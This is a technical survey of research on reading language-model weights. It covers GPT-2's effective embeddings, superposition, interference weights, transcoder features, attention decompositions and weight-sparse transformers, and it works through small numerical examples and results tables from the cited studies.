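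Researchers have used a partial repair for GPT-2 Small. They pass each token's embedding through the first MLP layer and use the result as an "effective embedding". In a common version, the new vector for a token with embedding e is

e′ = e + W_out f(W_in e)

where f is the nonlinear function and the layer first normalizes e. They then put the vectors e′ in place of W_E and multiply out the QK and OV circuits as before. In the toy example, e′ is (0, 2), so the table correctly shows that the later head receives 2. GPT-2 Small has particular need of this because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its early layers may have to change a token's vector before later heads can use it.

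The repair requires no text, but it does run one layer of the network on 50,000 inputs. (Kundu's blind test of weight reading would have forbidden it.) It also leaves out several things:

- In a real text, the first attention layer adds information from other tokens before the first MLP layer reads the stream. The neuron that needs both "bank" and "river" would be silent in the effective embedding of "bank".
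- GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, and these change both the neurons' inputs and the scale of the normalization.
- A head in layer 9 reads a stream to which many more layers have added their outputs.
- The repair changes only the input side. Later MLP layers can still transform what the head writes before it reaches the unembedding.

The effective embedding is therefore most plausible for heads that depend on the identity of a single token, such as heads that copy names.

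### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

We could still explain an MLP layer if its neurons were easy to understand. We could find out which tokens activate a neuron, what it represents and how it affects later neurons, much as researchers had done with image networks. Elhage and colleagues had some reason to expect this to work. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage a network to give each neuron its own meaning, and there are four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

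In practice, they found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about attention heads. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In a comment added to the paper in February 2023, Olah wrote that another group had since found significant evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

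The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a vector has dimensions. For example, one dimension can store two features, each either 0 or positive, as h = f_1 − f_2. Computing max(0, h) recovers f_1, and computing max(0, −h) recovers f_2, unless both are positive. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the errors of this nonlinear readout become negligible as the features become rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each feature.

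Shi and colleagues also distinguish superposition from polysemantic neurons. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, although the features don't overlap. Rotating the axes to line up with the features would fix this, but no rotation can put 100 features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions.

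The residual stream is likely to need superposition even more than the MLP layers do. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, and together they have 100 neurons for each of its dimensions. Computing with features also takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task needs a wider layer than one that only stores the answers.

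### Good features still leave bad connections

Researchers can train a separate network to find features in superposition, then multiply out the weights between features instead of neurons. But even a perfect list of features would not give clean weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, showed this at Anthropic with models whose features they chose themselves. Each model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reads them back:

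x′ = max(0, W^T W x + b)

The model should return each feature unchanged, so its table of connections should be the identity matrix, but it is actually W^T W.

We can work out a small case by hand. Put five features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 72 degrees apart. Each entry of W^T W is then the cosine of the angle between two of them:

| Connection | Intended weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
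| a feature to itself | 1 | 1 |
| to either neighbour | 0 | 0.31 |
| to either of the other two | 0 | −0.81 |

With a bias of −0.31, a single active feature of size 1 gives 0.69 for itself and 0 for the other four. The false connections do no harm, although the output is too small. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, however, that feature receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 and appears in the output. The entries of 0.31 and −0.81 are interference weights. The model uses them in its calculation, but they exist only because the features share dimensions.

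Olah and colleagues first trained a model to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2% of the time. They stopped training early because the results then looked more like those from language models. They then trained a second model from a different random start and compared the two tables of weights. The intended connections were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

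In that model, the intended weights were also larger than the interference weights, so a reader could have ignored the small ones. This would not work in a more complicated model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to combine them according to a sparse random matrix instead of returning them unchanged. Its intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. The group had seen the same overlap in an earlier one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text. But they had to search for a toy setting that produced it, and found none that kept all the properties they wanted when trained to convergence.

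They proposed two ways to tell intended weights from interference:

- Work out what the connection's weight would be if the model had enough dimensions for every feature, and count any difference from the actual weight as interference.
- Remove the connection and measure the change in the model's loss. If the loss doesn't rise, the connection is interference.

Both require data as well as weights, and both become impractical at scale. Anthropic already trains feature-finding networks with tens of millions of features, and ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that need less computation, such as the size of a weight, its average effect, and how often it has any effect. These looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful weights' benefit they kept than by how many useful weights they found. The group describes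 the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

Whether a connection is interference depends partly on the inputs. In the five-feature example, if two neighbouring features nearly always occurred together, a weight of 0.31 between them would help the model predict one from the other. The table would look the same whether or not they did, which limits what anyone can conclude from weights alone, even with the right features.

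Interference weights also complicate the original reason for studying weights, which was to understand how a model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. An interference weight may do nothing on ordinary text and still matter on an unusual input. One hypothesis is that these weights help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably mostly ignore interference weights, because they don't reflect anything that training favoured, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

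### From "IN" to "utions"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a model trained on English text and code. The model had one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 1,024 neurons, a stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a separate network that approximates the layer's output using 4,096 features, most of which are inactive at any time. Multiplying out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

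One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". In the direct path from tokens to logits, the largest entry for "IN" is "utions". That continuation never occurs in the training text, so this entry can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because the direct, attention and MLP paths all raise its logit somewhat, while their strongest errors fall on different tokens.

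The direct path is the table W_U W_E, whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens, so neither a bad dictionary nor a polysemantic neuron can explain this example. Someone who searched the table for its largest entries, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021 to find skip-trigrams, would have listed "IN" followed by "utions" among the model's strongest bigrams.

Turner and colleagues rank weights by effectiveness instead, which estimates how much a connection changes the model's predictions on real text. Let c be what a connection adds to the logit of one output token, and let p be the probability the model gives that token. The effectiveness is then the average over the text of

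½ c² p(1 − p)

A connection that adds 3 to an output with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045, while one that adds 1 to an output with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08. By this measure, "Utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the best connections from "IN", and "E" moves up to second behind "T". But the probabilities come from running the model, and Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens of text to compute the averages.

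The researchers removed connections and measured the change in the loss to find out whether each one helped or harmed. Large weights were sometimes useful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, and these connections helped. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script, and these connections were harmful. Ranking connections by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, but other harmful connections remained among the useful ones.

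Connections can also cancel. One feature is active mostly at line breaks in computer code, yet its largest direct weights come from positions in the text. The position signal arriving through the attention heads almost exactly offsets the direct one, so together they act roughly as a constant. Looking only at the direct weights could therefore wrongly suggest that the feature detects position. The connections that matter are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature inactive at those tokens.

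### How much can filtering remove?

Turner and colleagues then removed connections throughout the model, starting with the least effective:

| Connections kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 180 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 100 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model's loss at the end of training was about 3.33, so removing 70% of the connections raised it very little. Ranking the connections by size gave far worse results. With only 1% of the connections left, roughly as many as the original network has parameters, the filtered model performed badly.

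The remaining 30% is still about 100 million connections, in a network with a single layer. Better ranking probably can't reduce that number by much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half had a positive average effect, although many of these effects were tiny or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of removing connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing them together. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a whole network, and that further progress probably needs a better set of features.

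A ranking can also be learned. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component of a model a score. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k components with the highest scores, and replaces the values of the rest with those from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour. Because k varies, one ranking works for circuits of every size. The paper applies the method to interference weights in toy models and to components of language models. The method needs no hand-written formula for importance, but like the ranking by effectiveness, it doesn't rely on weights alone, because it learns from the model's behaviour on chosen inputs.

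### Two thirds of the parameters

Elhage and colleagues estimated how much of a standard transformer their method leaves out. In a layer with a 768-dimensional residual stream, the query, key, value and output matrices of all the heads have 4 × 768² entries in total, or about 2.4 million. The MLP's two matrices, W_in and W_out, have that many each, or about 4.7 million together. MLP layers therefore hold two thirds of the parameters, not counting the embedding and unembedding. Less than one third of the parameters can be understood without the MLP layers, because many attention heads read from them or write to them.

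This argument rests on parameter counts, and nobody measured how many heads work independently of MLP layers. A small share of the parameters can also account for important behaviour. Elhage and colleagues reported that large models form many induction heads, which use K-composition with a previous-token head, as in their two-layer model.

Later work has improved the tools for studying MLP layers but has not overturned the estimate. In his 2023 comment, Olah still called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. Turner and colleagues' transcoder extends the expansion past an MLP layer, but training it requires the model's activations, and the result was still too dense to read. Neither Olah nor Turner and colleagues give a new figure for the share.

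Grouped-query attention can reduce attention's share further. If eight heads share each pair of key and value matrices and the MLP layer stays the same size, attention falls from 33% of a layer's parameters to about 22%.

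## What can still be read from the weights of full language models?

The first attention layer of a language model comes before any MLP layer, so its input is only token embeddings and, in models such as GPT-2, position vectors. The token tables of 2021 therefore still apply to it, however many layers follow. For later layers, researchers have had to add information from outside the weights, such as a list of word pairs, a set of known heads, or features learned from text.

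### The first layer

Layer normalization is easy to account for in GPT-2's first layer, because the scale σ there depends only on the token and its position. With about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, σ has about 51 million possible values, all computable from the embeddings. Apart from biases, the attention score then splits into the same four token and position terms as in the 2021 models, each divided by the scales of the destination and the source.

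*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) decomposes GPT-2's first-layer attention to study how the model rejoins split words. When a tokenizer cuts "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", the early layers are thought to combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Kamoda and colleagues used individual terms of the decomposition to explain why first-layer heads favour nearby tokens and attend from one piece of a word to another.

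In an invented example, the token term at "alph" adds 2 to the score of any "R", and the position term adds 3 to the score of the token just before. An "R" directly before "alph" then scores 5, and an "R" ten tokens earlier scores 2. The nearer "R" gets about 20 times as much attention, so the head mostly joins pieces of the same word.

This analysis used only the model's weights, whereas earlier studies of the same stage ran the model on chosen inputs, replaced some of its internal values and observed how its predictions changed. But the decomposition covers attention in only one layer, and the model may need several layers to rejoin a word that was split into tokens.

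### Reading one head at a time

For a head near the end of the network, the unembedding can provide a second set of token vectors for reading the weights. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero). If earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. This reduces the model's tendency to repeat words too readily.

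The weights show both halves of this mechanism. The residual stream at the destination already points partly towards the token the model is about to predict, so McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding vectors on the query side of the QK table. On the key side they used the effective embeddings from the first MLP layer. In this table, tokens mostly match themselves. The diagonal of the OV table is negative, whereas a copying head's is positive.

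The study relied on data both to find the head and to check the explanation of what it does. Earlier experiments on narrow tasks had singled out the head because it pushed the model away from the correct answer. To test the explanation, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on web text and removed everything the head did except copy suppression. By their measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head may have other roles, since Yamagiwa and colleagues report that it also scores highly as an induction head.

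In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) searched all of a model's heads for those that perform a chosen function. A person supplies pairs of tokens that illustrate the function, such as countries and their capitals. The method multiplies out each head's OV circuit and scores the head by the fraction of pairs in which the second token is among the strongest outputs for the first. The top-1 rate for copying is a special case, in which each token is paired with itself.

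Elhelo and Geva tested 20 such functions in six language models. The scores correlated with the heads' outputs when the models ran, and removing high-scoring heads affected the corresponding predictions. The search requires word pairs but no running text. It also doesn't use the QK matrix, so a high score means that the head would produce the capital if it attended to the country, but not that it ever attends to the country.

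### Links between heads

In GPT-2 Small, researchers can compare links computed from weights with a known circuit. Earlier experiments had identified the heads that complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. Yamagiwa and colleagues took their labels from these experiments and added some previous-token and induction heads that they found by running the model, giving 36 labelled heads out of 144.

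They then ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by several measures, and scored each ranking by how well it put labelled heads near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.25, the share of heads with labels. "Queries", "keys" and "values" in the table refer to the part of the later head that reads the earlier head's output:

| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
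|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score using only the writing and reading matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA, a general measure of similarity | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity, another general measure | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The 2021 composition score does barely better than chance on average. The Projection Kernel, which compares directions and ignores the sizes of the weights, is the best measure for queries and keys, but three others are better for values. The Projection Kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B.

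Some of the strongest links match the known circuit. For instance, head 8.10, which helps later heads avoid the repeated name, has a strong link to the queries of head 9.6, which copies the correct name. But even the 30 strongest links of each kind leave out known connections from the heads that detect the repetition. The labels also come mostly from one task, so if a measure finds a real link between heads that serve another purpose, the test counts it as a mistake.

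The Projection Kernel also led to a new finding about head 4.7, which reads from directions that many earlier heads write to and writes to directions that many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that the head attends to its own position and passes on what it reads there. They then measured its attention patterns and found that each position does attend mostly to itself. It is unclear what the head contributes, because the residual stream would carry the same information forward without it.

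They had less success reading what a head writes. They projected the unembedding vectors onto each head's output subspace and listed the tokens with the largest projections. The list for head 10.6 included many words about politics. They compared the heads' lists with the tokens that the heads promoted on web text and found no meaningful pattern.

### Several functions inside one head

A head with several functions may be easier to read if we first split its matrices into singular patterns. *Talking Heads* had shown that heads in GPT-2 communicate through a few singular directions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for different functions inside a single head by decomposing every QK, OV and MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small, with the biases folded in.

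The weights supply the directions, but a task decides which ones to keep. Ahmad and colleagues gave each direction an adjustable factor between 0 and 1, then trained the factors on sentences from the task. The training rewarded the model for keeping its original predictions while using as few directions as possible. The results varied between tasks:

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before and after | Exact match with the original model |
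|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name (John or Mary) | 91.3% | 0.79 and 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Choose the right pronoun | 96.8% | 0.77 and 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Continue with a larger number | 95.2% | not reported | 0.33 |

Keeping a small share of the directions preserves much of the model's behaviour on names and pronouns, but on numbers the reduced model matches the original only a third of the time.

In head 9.6, the first singular direction responds to the first token of a text. The seventh separates names from actions, with an average of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one example, "Kevin" scores 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 at its second. Ahmad and colleagues found these meanings by running example sentences through the model and looking at the values.

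The 28th direction would be easy to miss in a list of the strongest patterns. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values also preserved the model's behaviour much less well than keeping the trained selection. The size of a singular value therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether its direction matters for a task. The method also cannot separate two functions that share one direction, because it can only weaken or keep the directions that the decomposition provides. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that singular directions are not guaranteed to match meaningful functions.

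### A token table for each layer

The effective embedding is computed by passing each token through the first MLP layer. In the preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) builds a separate table of token vectors for every layer. Oskin places each token at a fixed position in many texts and averages the layer's MLP input vectors at that position. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by these averages gives a list of the tokens that should activate the neuron most.

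The lists are accurate only for a neuron's strongest inputs. In Oskin's main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, they recovered the eight strongest inputs at a rate of 58.9%, or 37 times chance. For weaker inputs, the agreement fell below chance. About three quarters of what drives a neuron also corresponds to nothing in the vocabulary.

The estimated links between components depend heavily on the choice of dictionary. When Oskin described the earlier component with the unembedding and the later one with its own layer's table, the estimated links had a correlation of −0.02 with the measured ones. Using the later layer's table for both components raised the correlation to 0.28.

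Output weights are harder to use. According to Oskin, a neuron's output column only narrows the tokens the neuron promotes to about a seventh of the vocabulary, which would be some 7,000 tokens. Oskin therefore names a neuron's output from the predictions it contributes to when the model runs.

A model can be readable and still be of poor quality. Oskin trained the same architecture eight times, and three of the runs failed to reach normal quality. The three failed models scored higher on an earlier version of the readability measure (40.7 to 49.2) than the five good ones (33.6 to 38.4).

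### Features in place of tokens

Learned features can represent concepts that have no token. A transcoder gives each feature one vector that it reads with and one that it writes. The dot product of an earlier feature's writing vector and a later feature's reading vector is the direct weight between them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to turn these products into global weights, which would describe the connections between features on any text.

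Many of these products are interference weights. To reduce them, the group multiplied each weight by the average activity of the earlier feature, counting mainly the places where the later feature was active. Suppose features A and B both have a connection to feature G:

| Connection | Weight | Average activity of the earlier feature when G is active | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to G | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
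| B to G | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The correction moves A far ahead of B because B is almost never active at the same time as G. On a different collection of texts, where B's activity alongside G averaged 0.5, B's corrected weight would be 1, and B would rank above A even though the model had not changed.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that even after the correction, the global weights were so noisy that clean circuits required a separate analysis of each prompt. Olah and colleagues write that they had turned to such analyses, called attribution graphs, mainly to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph explains one output on one text, so it lacks the generality that made weights attractive.

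Even the uncorrected weights depend on data, because a transcoder learns its features from a model's activity on a collection of texts. If a concept never appears in those texts, nothing in training leads the transcoder to learn a feature for it, and the table will have no row for it even if the model can compute it. Training also rewards reproducing the activity with few active features, whether or not those features follow the model's own steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes true-or-false functions by a known mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, gave the right outputs but replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step connections.

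### Attention between features

We can rewrite attention scores in terms of features too. Suppose the stream at the destination is a sum of feature vectors d_f with activities a_f, and the stream at the source is a sum of vectors d_g with activities b_g. Leaving out normalization and the part of the stream that the features miss, the score is

Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (d_f^T W_QK d_g)

The factor in brackets is an entry in a QK table, with features in place of tokens. If it is 1.5 for a pair of features with activities of 2 and 3, that pair adds 9 to the score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use these pairs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain why a head attends to a particular token. The table entries are fixed once we have the features, but the activities depend on the text. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 pairs to sort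 through.

Gao and colleagues regard this as progress on explaining attention patterns. They add that many heads usually contribute to the connection between two features, so the result is rarely a simple circuit.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training a feature dictionary. They choose a property, such as being a fruit, and collect two sets of query-key pairs. The query and key match on the property in one set and differ in the other. They average the matrices q k^T within each set, then subtract one average from the other to cancel whatever the two sets have in common.

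For a small example, let two properties z_1 and z_2 each be +1 or −1, and let the head produce the query (2z_1, z_2) and the key (z_1, z_2). If we compare pairs that agree on z_1 with pairs that disagree, and the values of z_2 are unrelated in both, we get:

```
agree      disagree     difference
[2 0]      [-2 0]       [4 0]
[0 0]      [ 0 0]       [0 0]
```

The difference has rank 1, so this head uses one dimension to compare z_1. The singular vectors of the difference give the query direction and the key direction that carry z_1. In trained toy heads, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When the head had too few, the properties overlapped and the estimates were wrong.

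Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, which are much larger than GPT-2 Small. In one test, Llama read a list of items and had to pick those in a given category. The researchers chose the three heads that attended most selectively to the right items. Five categories, including fruits and animals, each took up one dimension. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional space moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, but not all of it, so the heads must use other information as well.

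In a second test, prompts assigned nine objects to nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. Object order usually took up two or three dimensions, and object identity nine or ten. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to another box.

The method needs no trained features, but the matrices come from queries and keys recorded on thousands of prompts. A person also has to name the property first, so the method can locate a suspected feature but can't list the features a head uses.

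### Models trained to be readable

To leave fewer weights to read, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes this training method as a straightforward way to ensure a model has no interference weights.

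To compare sparse models with ordinary dense ones, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest components that could still perform the task when every other component was fixed at its average value. At the same overall loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing a circuit's components while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on its task.

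One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the type from the second. The circuit needs nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections in total. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without data from the task.

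They were less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied closely. The main components of a circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100 connections. The main components of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

The bracket circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.05 among 40. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would fail to detect the nesting in a long list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

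Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a given size, sparser weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to explain the most capable models in full.

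They also tried to use a sparse model to understand a dense one, by training the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

The search selects only for low loss and small size, so it can find a circuit that performs the task but isn't the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence of this problem. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

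Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". To pass, a rule had to satisfy three conditions:

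- Restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of its effect on the loss.
- Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%.
- The rule applies to no more than half of all positions.

The share of nonzero weights that passed fell when the researchers tested the rules on new text:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten more samples |
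|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they come from running the model on text.

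Two other approaches are parameter decomposition and bilinear MLP layers. Parameter decomposition splits weight matrices into simpler learned components. According to *Interpreting LM Parameters*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, it works for both attention and MLP layers. Bilinear MLP layers replace the usual nonlinear function with a product of two linear maps that researchers can analyse from the weights.
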